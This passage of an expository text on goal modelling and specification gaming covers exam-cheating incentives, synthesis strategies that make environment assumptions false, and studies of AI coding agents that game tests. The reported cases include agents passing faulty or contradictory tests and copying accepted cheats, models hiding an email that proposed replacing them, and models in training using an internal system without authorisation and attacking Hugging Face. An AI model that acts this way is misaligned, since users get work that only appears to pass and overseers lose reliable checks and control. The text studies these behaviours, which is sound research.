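The examiners can change more than the penalty. Even with F = 0, cheating is no longer worthwhile if they catch 60% of cheaters, or if better teaching lowers the cost of studying to 3. Lowering that cost also benefits honest candidates, so choosing this option means treating part of the problem as a conflict to balance.

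More generally, if a pass is worth V, studying costs c and the examiners catch cheaters with probability p, cheating pays when

F < c/p − V

A more valuable certificate therefore makes cheating less attractive, because a cheater who is caught loses more. At V = 20 the examiners need no penalty. This result assumes that studying guarantees a pass. If only 60% of those who study pass, the required penalty rises from about 23 when a pass is worth 10 to about 27 when it is worth 20.

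Candidates also differ in how hard they find studying. If the effort counts as 8 for someone, honest work is worth only 2 to them, and cheating is the better choice until the penalty reaches about 17. Someone for whom the effort counts as 10 or more would gain nothing by studying, so their alternative to cheating is to stay away, and the penalty has to reach about 23 to deter them. A penalty of 10 deters only candidates who find studying no harder than the one in the example. Aiyer and colleagues assume that the rational nodes' utility function is known, and the examiners have to make a similar assumption about candidates, because an i* model can show what candidates want but not how much they want it.

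At exactly F = 10, studying and cheating are equally good for the candidate in the example, and the definitions of rational behaviour give different answers. The table compares these definitions and adds an agent who puts harm first, reversing the spiteful player's order of preferences. The table assumes that cheaters are incompetent, so each one who gets through makes the exam's goal fail.

| Agent | F = 9 | F = 10 | F = 11 |
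|---|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | Studies | Studies | Studies |
| Rational, as Aiyer and colleagues define it | Cheats | Studies | Studies |
| Selfish and indifferent to the examiners | Cheats | Either | Studies |
| Own payoff first, then harm to the examiners | Cheats | Cheats | Studies |
| Harm to the examiners first, then own payoff | Cheats | Cheats | Cheats |

Aiyer and colleagues justify their rule for ties on the grounds that breaking the rules takes effort. Examiners who do not want to rely on this can set the penalty slightly above 10, which is enough to deter even the spiteful player.

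### Why a penalty may not stop a saboteur

The agent in the last row of the table is a saboteur. It cheats however large the penalty F is, because cheating produces an undeserved certificate 70% of the time and studying never does.

A saboteur who puts a finite value on harm is easier to deter in theory. With the harm term h included, cheating is worth 7 − 0.3F + 0.7h, and it pays when

F < 10 + 7h/3

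For h = 30 the penalty has to reach 80, and for h = 300 it has to reach 710. But the examiners do not know h, and they can only impose a limited penalty. If the largest penalty is equivalent to a loss of 500, a saboteur with an h above 210 will still go ahead.

The penalty may fall on someone other than the saboteur. Suppose a rival professional body wants to discredit the exam and hires ordinary candidates to cheat. With a penalty of 100, cheating is worth −23 to a candidate and studying is worth 4, so the rival has to offer a little over 27 for each attempt. Since 70% of attempts succeed, each undeserved certificate costs the rival about 39 on average. A higher penalty raises this cost, but a rich rival can keep paying it.

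The same goes for other defences based on incentives. In the file-sharing example, copying the other computer's behaviour works only because that computer's goal is to download. A computer whose only goal was to stop the first from downloading would never upload, and receiving no uploads in return would not affect its goal.

Against a saboteur, the examiners have to make cheating less likely to succeed, as they would against any attacker in an anti-model. This is difficult if the saboteur can try repeatedly. If the examiners caught 90% of cheaters, a saboteur who hired ten candidates would still have a 65% chance of getting at least one undeserved certificate.

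Assuming that every agent is malicious gives a strong guarantee, but one that may be impossible to achieve. Bruyère, Meunier and Raskin (2014) explain in *Secure Equilibria in Weighted Games* that a strategy that defeats a completely hostile environment also works against an environment with any other objective. However, such a strategy may not exist, even when another strategy would work against the environment's real objective. For the exam, a strategy against malicious candidates would have to prevent every incompetent candidate from ever passing, which is probably impossible, whereas a moderate penalty is enough to deter most people who only want a certificate.

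The backup service can combine incentives with a limit on malicious nodes because it keeps working even when up to about a third of its nodes misbehave, but the exam's goal fails with the first undeserved certificate. Even if the examiners weakened the goal to allow a small share of undeserved certificates, a saboteur who needed only one for a newspaper story would still succeed.

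## How an agent can defeat a goal while meeting its requirement

Candidates who buy answers break the examiners' rules, and a large enough penalty makes this unprofitable. An agent that games its specification meets the requirement the analyst gave it but defeats the goal, and it may do so without breaking any written rule.

### Where the goal model is wrong

A refinement claims that a requirement R and domain properties D together achieve a goal G. If the agent meets R and the stakeholders still don't get what they want, at least one of three things is wrong with the model:

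- D is false, as in the online exam, where a score of 60% does not imply competence.
- R and D do not entail G, because the analyst left out a subgoal.
- G holds as written but is not what the stakeholders want. For example, if the examiners defined competence as knowing the syllabus on the day of the exam, a candidate who forgot it a week later would satisfy G.

The agent has done its part in each case.

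Gaming therefore differs from error, in which the agent fails R, and from an attack, in which an outsider exploits a vulnerability. Errors and attacks both occur with coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run software. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports that these agents routinely call software packages that do not exist, which is an error. Attackers exploit this by registering the invented names in advance, so that a program looking for the missing package can get their code instead. Gaming needs no outsider, because the agent responsible for R meets it in a way that leaves G unachieved.

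### The requirement gap and the model gap

Krentsel and colleagues describe software development as a loop. A developer or coding agent revises an implementation P until an evaluator E, such as a test suite, accepts it:

E(P, R, M) = pass

Here R is the recorded requirements and M is the assumed environment, including the test data. The formula omits the stakeholders' actual intent, I, and the real world, W. The requirement gap is the difference between R and I, and the model gap is the difference between M and W.

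Their R covers everything the stakeholders have written down, including goals, so it is broader than a requirement in KAOS. Their terms correspond to problems in a goal model roughly as follows:

| Problem in the goal model | Name in the framework |
|---|---|
| The written goal is not what stakeholders want | Requirement gap |
| A subgoal is missing | Requirement gap |
| A domain property or expectation is false | Model gap |
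| The agent violates its requirement and the tests miss it | Evaluation gap |

A formal proof can close the evaluation gap by showing that P satisfies R in every situation M allows, but it cannot show that R matches I or that M matches W. Engineers can close those two gaps only for narrowly bounded problems. If stakeholders want only the correct sum modulo 256 from an 8-bit adder, an engineer can write that down exactly and check all 65,536 pairs of inputs. Krentsel and colleagues argue that, for open and changing systems, nobody can generally certify that either gap is closed.

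They define reward hacking as a case in which E accepts an implementation that violates the stakeholders' intent, and the search selected that implementation because one of the two gaps improved its score. The definition depends on how the implementation was produced, so the same bug can count as reward hacking or as a plain error. One example is a race, a bug that appears only when two parts of a program use the same data at an unlucky moment. Programmers prevent races with locks. A race that slips past the tests by accident is a plain error. It is reward hacking if an agent removes the locks to make the program faster and the tests accept the result because their workload never triggers the race.

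An agent can defeat a goal through a gap in the requirement alone, even when every assumption about the environment is true. In one of their cases, an optimiser had to balance the load among the "experts" of an AI model, which are subnetworks that each process part of the input. It improved its balance score by sending some experts no traffic. The objective left out the subgoal of covering all the experts, so a more realistic test environment would not have exposed the problem.

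### A key-value store that did not store values

A key-value store is a database that saves a value under each key and returns it on request. *The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems* (Liu, Krentsel and colleagues, 2026) presents Jitskit, in which coding agents write a whole store for a particular workload and revise it repeatedly to increase its throughput, the number of operations per second. On a workload from YCSB, a standard benchmark, the agents made no progress for about 12 rounds, and then throughput rose about sixfold. A human reviewer, surprised by the gain, read the code and found a pseudo-random number generator in the part that reads values.

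The benchmark computes each value from its key and a small seed. The program saved only a 16-byte seed for each key and recomputed the value on every read. The results matched what the benchmark had written, so the program passed the correctness checks.

The gain came from saving memory. In the paper's example specification, 250 million values of 100 bytes each take up 25 GB and the memory budget is 8 GB, so a store that holds the actual values has to keep fetching them from disk. The seeds would take up only 4 GB.

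As a goal tree, the case looks like this:

```
G  Clients read back the value they last wrote
├─ R  The store passes every correctness test
│     (assigned to the coding agent)
├─ D  A store that passes the tests also works
│     for clients                        FALSE
└─ S  The store keeps the values that
      clients supply                     MISSING

O  The store passes every test, and some client
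   reads back a value it did not write
```

The obstacle O, like the one in the exam, is compatible with R but contradicts D, so an analyst who treats D as a fact will not find O. D is false because the benchmark's values follow a formula that clients' values need not follow.

The tree makes the coding agent responsible for passing the tests, although the written specification also said that a read returns the last value written. The program would violate that sentence, taken literally, as soon as a client wrote a value the generator could not produce. But it complied for all the values in the benchmark, the only ones the evaluator could check.

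Krentsel and colleagues recommend repairing both the requirement and the benchmark, but the tree suggests that repairing the benchmark is more important. If the test values are random, no program can return 100 bytes after saving only 16, so a store that passes must have kept the values in some form. If S were added to the specification without changing the test data, somebody would have to read the code to check it. S is still useful for situations that ordinary reads do not cover, such as a restart, when a store that held everything in memory would lose its data. Liu, Krentsel and colleagues therefore propose adding hidden randomness to the values, along with tests of restarts and memory pressure.

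SWE-bench Pro tests whether AI models can fix problems in real software. It assumes the domain property that a model that produces a fix has worked it out. Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool, found this property false for one model, Opus 4.8 Max, which had looked up 63% of its successful fixes. When Cursor repaired the property by sealing the projects' change histories and restricting internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

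Looked-up fixes made up about 55 percentage points of the original score, but the score fell by only 14 points. Assuming the model still failed the tasks it had failed before, it could work out about three-quarters of the fixes it had previously looked up. An agent can therefore game a task that it is able to do honestly.

### Making an assumption false

The benchmark's values were predictable before the coding agent wrote any code. An agent can also make an assumption false by its own actions. The clearest examples come from reactive synthesis, which is program synthesis for software that keeps responding to its environment. The designer supplies a formula

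Ass → Gua

which means that if the environment satisfies the assumptions, the program delivers the guarantees. A tool then computes a program that makes the formula true whatever the environment does. However, an implication is also true when its first part is false. Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014), in *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, compare this to a coach who promises to win a match provided that none of the team's players gets injured. The coach can keep the promise by winning, or by injuring a player.

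One of their examples has two assumptions and a guarantee:

1. Assumption: the environment keeps sending requests for ever.
2. Assumption: after each request, it sends no more until it gets a grant.
3. Guarantee: the program grants every request in the next step.

A program that never grants anything satisfies the formula. After the first request, the environment must either stop sending requests, which violates the first assumption, or send another before receiving a grant, which violates the second. In a goal model, the assumptions are expectations on the environment, the guarantee is the goal, and the implication is the program's requirement. The program meets its requirement by making it impossible for the environment to fulfil both expectations.

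Synthesis tools regularly produce such programs. *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck, 2019) describes two robots in a maze with two rows of three cells, where walls allow movement between the rows only in the middle column. One robot must keep visiting the upper left and lower right corners. It can do this only if the other robot does not block the middle forever, so the designer assumes that the other robot keeps visiting the remaining two corners. A standard tool produced a strategy in which the first robot waits until the other is in the upper row, then moves into the lower left corner and stays there. The other robot can no longer reach that corner, so the assumption is false, which makes the formula true even though neither robot does its job.

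Researchers have proposed several remedies:

- **Enforce guarantees step by step.** A stricter reading of the formula forbids the program to break a guarantee before the environment has broken an assumption. Bloem and colleagues show that this rules out the program that never grants, but only because the guarantee has a deadline. If the program merely has to grant each request eventually, it never breaks the guarantee at any particular moment, and withholding grants works again.
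- **Restrict the assumptions.** *Optimal Assumptions for Synthesis* (2016) considers "ensurable" assumptions, which no strategy of the program can falsify. This is safe but excludes useful assumptions. The one in the maze is not ensurable, and without some assumption about the other robot the task has no solution.
- **Design both sides.** Assume-guarantee synthesis looks for a pair of programs that satisfy both specifications, and that still do so if the designer replaces either program with another that meets its own specification. Bloem and colleagues give an example in which two programs can satisfy both specifications together, but no pair survives such a replacement.
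- **Keep the assumptions achievable.** Majumdar and colleagues require that, at every point, the environment still has some way to satisfy its assumptions. In the maze, this produces a strategy in which the robots take turns in the middle.

The last remedy is the most direct. Its worst-case complexity matches that of the standard method, though it took about ten times as long in the mazes. It assumes that the environment can use any way left open. If the other robot had to return to the lower left corner to recharge before going on, the new strategy could still block it.

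The condition is also hard to add to a goal model. Majumdar and colleagues show that no condition on individual runs can express it, because a single run doesn't show what else the environment could have done. KAOS goals are conditions on individual runs, so an analyst cannot add "leave the environment able to meet its expectations" as another formal subgoal.

### Obstruction without a goal of obstructing

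The maze algorithm finds the positions from which the robot can satisfy the formula, then chooses moves that keep the robot in those positions. Its objective contains no reward for blocking the other robot. When Majumdar and colleagues changed the rules so that the other robot could jump over the first, blocking no longer worked, and the same algorithm produced strategies in which the first robot visited its corners.

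A small learning system can end up in the same position. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) describes a neural network that controls a cleaning robot on a grid of 25 cells, four of them dirty. The robot can carry dirt to a bin or cover it with a rug. The network learned by trial and error, with rewards based on a sensor's count of cells that did not look dirty and small bonuses for moving towards dirt or the bin. After 500 training episodes, the robot covered two patches of dirt and took none to the bin.

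Both systems have h = 0 in the notation used for saboteurs, where h is the value an agent places on making the goal fail. Krentsel and colleagues likewise write that reward hacking requires neither deception nor an intention to evade evaluation. Searching for a high score, or for any strategy that satisfies a formula, is enough to produce an obstacle. Whether language models know when they are gaming their tasks is a separate question.

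Since h is zero, a penalty that makes the shortcut unattractive should be enough. Osei tested a penalty that took points from the robot for covering dirt and for still carrying dirt at the end of an episode. The robot then covered nothing and delivered two of the four patches. Osei also trained this robot for longer and gave it examples of cleaning without the shortcut, so the experiment does not show how much the penalty alone achieved.

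The penalty has an unusual property. Over any episode,

patches that stop looking dirty = patches delivered + penalised events

The equation holds because a patch can stop looking dirty in only three ways: the robot delivers the dirt to the bin, covers it, or picks it up and never delivers it. Covering and abandoning dirt are therefore a complete set of obstacles to the goal that dirt which disappears from the sensor ends up in the bin. Osei could list every obstacle because the world has only 25 cells and six actions, but the designers of a key-value store have no complete list.

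### Why search finds gaps more often than chance would

An agent that searches for a high score does not pick an acceptable solution at random. Suppose that one in 1,000 candidate programs contains a shortcut that passes the tests and scores higher than any honest program. A developer who accepts the first candidate gets the shortcut 0.1% of the time. A search that draws n candidates independently and keeps the best gets it with probability

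1 − 0.999ⁿ

which is about 63% for 1,000 candidates and 99% for 5,000. The shortcut is just as rare among the candidates as before, but the search keeps it whenever it appears.

With only 50 random candidates, one for each round of a full Jitskit run, the probability would be about 5%. But coding agents do not choose candidates at random. After each round, Jitskit's agents receive the test results, the throughput and measurements such as how often the program accessed the disk. Krentsel and colleagues point out that this feedback also reveals what the evaluator rewards, so later candidates fit the evaluator better, whether or not they fit the stakeholders' intent.

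Shortcuts also tend to score well because they avoid work that the goal requires. In another Jitskit run, the program used each key directly as a storage slot number, which worked only because the test keys were whole numbers from a dense range. A proper method for assigning keys to slots reduced throughput by 17%, so the shortcut scored higher until a test with scrambled keys ruled it out. In the smallest maze, the blocking strategy needed 10 states and the cooperative one needed 46. The algorithm did not minimise strategy size, but the comparison shows how much simpler obstruction can be.

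An agent may learn a shortcut that scores about the same as honest behaviour if the shortcut is easier to find. Osei wrote two cleaning programs by hand, one honest and one that hid dirt, and their final sensor scores were almost equal, at 23.9 and 24.0. The robot can hide dirt with a single action, but to clean honestly it must pick up the dirt, travel to the bin and drop it. A robot that starts with random actions is therefore much more likely to discover hiding by chance.

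Search also affects which gaps survive testing. An early Jitskit specification set a memory budget of 8 GB without requiring the store to leave any of it free. The first workable program used all 8 GB while idle and ran out of memory within 30 seconds. This missing subgoal hurt the result, so the developers found it immediately and added it. Omitting the subgoal of storing values improved the result, and that gap was found only because a person thought the improvement was suspicious. The gaps that remain after many rounds will therefore tend to be those that help the score or do not affect it.

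The same shortcut appeared more than once, which is further evidence that it did not arise by chance. Liu, Krentsel and colleagues also ran Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, without Jitskit's additional checks, and report that it gamed four of the 18 specifications. On one of these, based on requests to a photo service, its program saved only a prefix for each key and recomputed the value on every read, much as Jitskit's program had done.

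Jitskit has an auditor, another AI agent that periodically looks for shortcuts and adds tests against them. Even so, one finished store silently dropped data when it had to search more than 64 slots, with a code comment that this should be extremely rare. None of the finished stores reclaimed space from old data, because the 30-second test never filled the available space.

*BAITBENCH*, by Prasad and colleagues (2026), gives an idea of how often agents use an available gap. The researchers planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks. The shortcuts raised the public test score and broke no stated rule. Agents took them in 57.1% of runs, and instructions against doing so barely lowered that rate. The figure doesn't measure how common such gaps are in ordinary tasks, because the researchers planted these.

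Small gaps in a requirement matter more when an agent is better at searching for ways to meet it. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, compare a goal given to an AI agent to a law, because people who would profit from a law's loopholes put effort into finding them. They warn that greater computing power could amplify a small ambiguity in an instruction. Limiting the search would reduce this risk, but it would also rule out useful surprises. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, collected 26 accounts of unexpected AI behaviour, including exploits and discoveries such as a famous move in the board game Go that experts first took for a mistake. They argue that the same optimisation process produces both. They chose the cases for being surprising, so the collection doesn't show how common either is.

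In obstacle analysis, the analyst should therefore ask of each domain hypothesis whether the agent could score higher, or reach the same score with less work, if the hypothesis were false. This is a better guide to the likelihood of gaming than how rare the shortcut is among all possible programs. For the hypothesis "the test values are as unpredictable as clients' values", the answer is yes, because predictable values let the agent use less memory. The analyst should then treat the obstacle as likely, even if no human programmer would think of exploiting it.

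## Whether AI agents that game their task do so intentionally

The maze algorithm and the cleaning robot defeated their designers' goals without representing what the designers wanted. A language model can read an instruction, explain its purpose and judge whether a program serves that purpose. People therefore tend to say that a language model cheated when it games its task, which suggests that it meant to.

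"On purpose" can mean several things, and the evidence is much better for some of them than for others. Four questions keep them apart:

1. Awareness: does the agent represent that its action departs from what people wanted?
2. Means: does it choose the action as a means to its score?
3. Responsiveness: does it change course when the shortcut stops paying?
4. Hostility: does it want the system's goal to fail for its own sake?

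The answers to these questions can differ for the same agent. A candidate who buys exam answers knows that the examiners object, buys them to pass and would stop if they no longer worked, but has nothing against the exam. The maze algorithm has no awareness, but it is responsive, since it stopped producing blocking strategies once the other robot could jump.

### What it means to act for a reason

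Under the philosopher Daniel Dennett's permissive account of agency, the intentional stance, an observer treats something as an agent with an objective whenever this helps them understand its behaviour. The stance clearly works for language models that write software, but it doesn't settle which objective they have. "The model wants a high score" and "the model wants to do what the user asked" predict the same behaviour as long as doing what the user asked is also the way to get a high score.

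Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, propose a stricter test. A system is an agent if it would adopt a different policy when its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe fails the test, because it would stay the same if the pipe were wider. A mouse that is looking for cheese passes. In their example, the mouse stands on ice between two squares and ends up on the side it chose 75% of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 90%, so going right finds it with probability

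0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70%

and going left finds it 30% of the time. If the experimenters usually put the cheese on the left instead, and the mouse can learn this, it will start going left.

A trained neural network generally fails this test, because it keeps behaving the same way when the effects of its actions change. The training process passes, because training in the changed environment would produce a different network. For example, it took a new training run with a penalty to produce a cleaning robot that did not cover dirt. A trained language model can change its behaviour without retraining, because it reacts to new information in its prompt.

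We must also distinguish the outcomes an agent intends from the side effects of its actions. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines an outcome as intended if another action would be just as good for the agent if it were guaranteed to produce that outcome too. For example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. If Bob were sure to get the money anyway, he would leave the garage alone, so he intends to get the money. If Alice's car were sure to be destroyed anyway, he would still start the fire, so he does not intend to destroy the car.

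Slightly simplified, an agent that follows policy π intends a set of outcomes Y when there is an alternative policy π̂ such that

E[U | π] ≤ E[U | π̂, with Y as π would have made it]

where U is the agent's utility, and no smaller set of outcomes would make this true.

The key-value store that saved only seeds shows how the definition separates gaming from sabotage. Suppose the coding agent's utility is the store's throughput, which is 6 with the shortcut and 1 without it, plus h if the clients' goal fails. As before, h is the value the agent places on that failure.

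| What the honest store is guaranteed to share with the shortcut | Utility of the honest store, h = 0 | Utility of the honest store, h = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 |
| High throughput | 6 | 6 |
| Failure of the clients' goal | 1 | 3 |
| Both | 6 | 8 |
| For comparison: the shortcut | 6 | 8 |

With h = 0, the honest store would be as good as the shortcut if it were guaranteed the same throughput, so the agent intends the throughput and the failure is a side effect. With h = 2, the honest store would be as good only if it were guaranteed the failure as well, so the agent intends both.

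This is what lawyers call direct intent. Indirect intent also covers side effects that are almost certain, such as the passengers' deaths when someone bombs a plane for the insurance money. By that wider standard, an agent that knows its shortcut will defeat the goal intends the failure even if h = 0. Awareness can therefore affect blame even when it doesn't change what the agent is trying to achieve.

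Nobody can look up a language model's utility function, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version of their definition of intention, based on whether the agent changes what it does when the outcome is guaranteed. They instructed GPT-4, an OpenAI model, to make a user say "banana". It stopped trying when the user said the word, but carried on when the user said "apple". They prove that the two versions agree if the agent always chooses the best policy and, in a tie, drops the one under examination. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how closely language models meet these conditions.

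### Whether the models know

The clearest evidence of awareness comes from o3, a model OpenAI released in 2025. METR, which tests AI models, caught it gaming several programming tasks. In one, o3 had to write a fast program and instead returned the answer that the scoring software had already computed. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that o3 answered "no" ten times out of ten when asked whether this plan adhered to the user's intention. On some other tasks, however, o3 reliably judged that its shortcuts were what the user wanted.

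An answer given afterwards does not prove that the model had the thought while it was working. METR also tried telling o3 in advance, by adding an instruction to the prompt of one task and counting how often its first response contained a plan to game. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reproduces the results as percentages of 20 runs each:

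| Added instruction | Runs with a plan to game the task |
|---|---|
| None | 16 of 20 |
| Use only methods that the task's designer probably intended | 19 of 20 |
| Do not cheat | 16 of 20 |
| Do not reward hack | 14 of 20 |
| Take no shortcuts, because researchers will use the result in work on Alzheimer's disease | 14 of 20 |

Differences of two or three runs could easily be chance. But the high rates in every row make it hard to argue that o3 gamed this task because nobody had told it not to.

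*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) changes the tests in programming problems so that they contradict the written specification, then tells models to follow the specification. Any program that passes must therefore violate it. Even when the prompt also told the models to stop and explain if they found a faulty test, GPT-5 passed 54% of one set of realistic software tasks and Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50%.

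On a set of simpler problems, changing the prompt from the loosest wording to the strictest cut GPT-5's rate from 92% to 1% and o3's from over 85% to 33%. Under the loosest prompt, the models had to both follow the specification and pass all the tests, which was impossible. A model that passed the tests had followed one of those two instructions, so the 92% is weak evidence of a knowing violation. The rates under the strictest prompt are better evidence because that prompt included instructions for handling the conflict.

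Newer models sometimes recognise the conflict and refuse to exploit it. In *The Troy Moment*, Zhang (2026) gave seven of the contradictory software tasks to GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and recorded whether they edited an off-limits test file. The models edited the file in three of the 202 usable single-agent runs across all conditions. Fable reported the problem to a human in all 53 of its runs under the stricter instructions.

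All three edits, two by Sol and one by Gemini, came after a false message that someone had authorised the edit. If the models believed the message, they may not have thought of the edit as unwanted. Sol considered making the edit in five of its seven runs with this message and unrestricted tools, and declined in three of those five. The study counts only edits to the protected file, so it would miss a program that passed the faulty test in some other way.

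o3 was therefore aware of the conflict on many tasks, though not all. Claude Fable 5.1 was also aware of it but did not act on the opportunity.

### Whether a model's reasoning can be trusted

Much of the evidence on whether models know they are gaming a task comes from their chain of thought, the text they write while they work. Rogero quotes reasoning in which OpenAI models in training call their own plans a "hack" and a "fudge". METR wrote a classifier to look for this kind of reasoning, and OpenAI ran it on 2,752 of METR's past queries to o3. METR then read the flagged passages and confirmed that the classifier had found real cases.

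However, the reasoning text might not reflect what caused the action. A model could write a justification that had no influence on its choice, or leave out the consideration that decided it. Zhang accepts reasoning text as evidence that a model has noticed a conflict, but not as evidence that the model is sincere or has hidden goals.

The objection is weaker for complicated shortcuts. METR gave models clues to the answers to problems and checked whether their written reasoning mentioned the clues. According to METR's *June August 2025 progress report* (2025), when a model could use a clue only by reasoning about it in writing, the text almost always contained enough for an automated monitor to notice that the model had used it. So a shortcut that takes many steps to work out is likely to show up in the written reasoning, though one that the model can take without thinking may not.

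The opposite error is also possible. Rogero cites a benchmark by Thaman in which models gave an explicit rationale in 72% of gaming episodes. Thaman interprets this as models often presenting exploits as legitimate problem-solving. A written rationale is evidence that the model chose the shortcut deliberately, but the model may still have thought the user would approve.

Reasoning text could also become less informative if developers penalise a model whenever its reasoning mentions a hack, because the model may learn to hack without mentioning it. METR warns of this, and Rogero cites experiments in which it happened. For a model trained this way, the absence of incriminating text is therefore weak evidence that it did not intend to hack.

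### Whether the score is the reason

A model that knowingly departs from the user's wishes might do so to get the score, or because it sees no other way to finish. One possible test, based on Ward and colleagues' definition, is to make an honest action satisfactory as well and see whether the model switches to it.

In a variation of their experiment, Zhong and colleagues let the models end a task by flagging it for a human. On the software tasks with contradictory tests, this option cut GPT-5's rate of gaming from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but had a much smaller effect on Claude Opus 4.1. A model can flag a contradiction only if it has noticed one, so GPT-5 could probably recognise the problem in most of the tasks it would otherwise have gamed.

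The result is some evidence against the idea that GPT-5 was only trying to get a high score. It usually flagged a task when allowed to, even though that meant giving up the chance to pass it. It may have been trying to finish in any acceptable way. Alternatively, permission to flag tasks may have clarified something about the user's wishes that the strict prompt had left unclear.

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) found a similar pattern in a broader set of eight settings, five of which do not involve coding. In one, a sales agent can reach its quota only by recording an invalid sale. In another, a model has to complete several written tasks, but the file for one is empty, and the scoring program checks only that each answer has the right format. Every leading model tested gamed the task at least some of the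 time in most of the settings. xAI's Grok 4 had the highest average rate, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 had the lowest.

Gaming in the empty-file setting fell to 7% for Grok 4 and below 3% for every other model when the instructions allowed models to skip a task they could not do. Across the three settings with impossible tasks, the option to give up greatly reduced gaming by the OpenAI and xAI models but did not reduce it for the others. Two separate research groups thus found that letting models give up reduces gaming more for OpenAI's models than for Anthropic's.

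An experiment by Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, described by Rogero, gives stronger evidence that models game their tasks because of the score itself. They trained versions of o3 to hold particular beliefs about what users and developers wanted and what the grading program would reward, then made the two conflict. The model strongly favoured what the grader would reward, and increasingly so as its training progressed. This is a more direct test than counting how often a model games its task, because it changes what the model believes about the score while keeping the task the same.

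Other results fit this explanation without proving it:

- Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. Gaming was between 32% and 170% more frequent afterwards, relative to the earlier rate. The average increase was 301% in coding settings and 43% elsewhere.
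- They also varied how much the models reasoned before acting. If gaming were a reflex, more thought might prevent it. All six models gamed more with high reasoning effort than with low, although the error bars overlapped for three of them. The two Claude models, however, gamed at least as often with no reasoning at all.
- METR found that o3 gamed 0.7% of runs on one collection of software tasks and more than 43 times as often on another, where it could read the entire scoring program. The second collection was also harder, so seeing the scoring program may not be the whole reason.

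The phrase "its score" is problematic because, as METR points out, a model receives no reward for doing well in an evaluation. It was rewarded during training, and may have learned to pursue anything that looks like a score. Kenton and colleagues' distinction between the training process and the finished model is useful here. Training selects whatever raises the reward, and the finished model may keep the habit without being rewarded for it.

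The evidence that models game their tasks as a means to an end is strongest for o3. GPT-5 seems to game partly because it lacks an approved alternative. There is too little evidence to tell whether the Claude models use gaming as a means.

### Whether they stop when it stops paying

Ward and colleagues' experiment gives the agent the outcome whether or not it takes the shortcut. Kenton and colleagues' test suggests another experiment, which leaves the shortcut available but breaks its connection with the score. An agent that takes the shortcut only for the score should then stop taking it.

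Two of the eight settings have this structure. In one, a customer service model must send each customer a link for rating the conversation. Leaving out the link protects the model's rating if the customer is angry, but gains nothing if the customer is friendly. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues measured how much more often each model withheld the link from angry customers than from friendly ones. In the other setting, a model that sorts a user's email sees a colleague's suggestion to replace either the user's email assistant, which is the model itself, or the user's assistant for Slack, a messaging service. They measured how much more often the model hid the suggestion when it was the one to be replaced.

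Both comparisons are ingenious, but their results have other possible explanations. A model might forget the link because an angry conversation ended badly, or hide the email to avoid being replaced, whatever its rating. The researchers also counted negative differences as zero, so chance alone would produce a small positive average.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments, the largest set on this question. Vaid gave agents programming problems with faulty tests and told them not to circumvent the tests. Some agents also saw a record of a teammate's work, including whether the evaluator had accepted or rejected each submission.

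Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #4* (2026) reports that, in one team experiment, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, compared with 4% of those that had seen only legitimate work. An accepted cheat shows an agent both how to cheat and that cheating works. Rejected cheats help separate the two because they show only the method. If agents cheat only for the score, rejection should discourage them. Newsroom America reports that apparent approval by the grading system did matter, which suggests that the agents were responding to it. But in a separate experiment, 59 of 172 agents (34%) cheated even though a reviewing AI rejected almost every improper solution. In networks of 256 agents, cheating rose from 11% to 30% over successive rounds after Vaid planted a violation, though warnings from agents that followed the rules limited its spread.

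The agents that cheated despite the rejections may have been copying what they had seen, or hoping that their own attempt would get through. Either way, they responded less to the rejections than a calculating cheat would. Most of the experiments used a single model, though. When Vaid compared models, Claude Opus 5.5 identified the faulty test in all 84 trials in which it saw an accepted cheat, while others were considerably more susceptible.

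Zhang also told agents that a peer had edited the protected test and that either nobody had penalised it or the system had reversed the edit as a violation. No agent made the edit in either condition, so the comparison cannot show whether punishment deters. The absence of edits contrasts sharply with Vaid's 94%, but Zhang used different models, and in most runs the instructions stated that a peer's behaviour does not create permission.

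Competition can also change an agent's behaviour. Google DeepMind set 100 agents to work on 71 open mathematical problems. They had solved 37 after 57 minutes, when one agent found a flaw in the grading program. Over the next 27 minutes, the agents used it to get the other 34 marked as solved. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, quotes the researchers' finding that some agents were reluctant at first but adopted the exploit under competitive pressure. Constantin (2026), in *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them*, says that 14% cheated despite instructions not to, and about a quarter reported the cheating. The agents that were reluctant at first but then cheated seem to have been aware of the rule and responded to what others gained by breaking it.

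When a shortcut stops working, an agent may also look for another one instead of doing the task as intended. According to Rogero, OpenAI discovered in July 2026 that models in training had been using an internal system without authorisation for two months. It removed their access and continued the training, and within days the models had found a new way to use the same system. Soon afterwards they attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently to cheat on their tests. The models were responsive in Kenton and colleagues' sense, because they changed their behaviour when their actions had different effects.

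The evidence for responsiveness is mixed. The OpenAI models in the July incident adapted quickly, but a third of the agents in one of Vaid's experiments kept using a method that almost never worked.

### Whether they want the goal to fail

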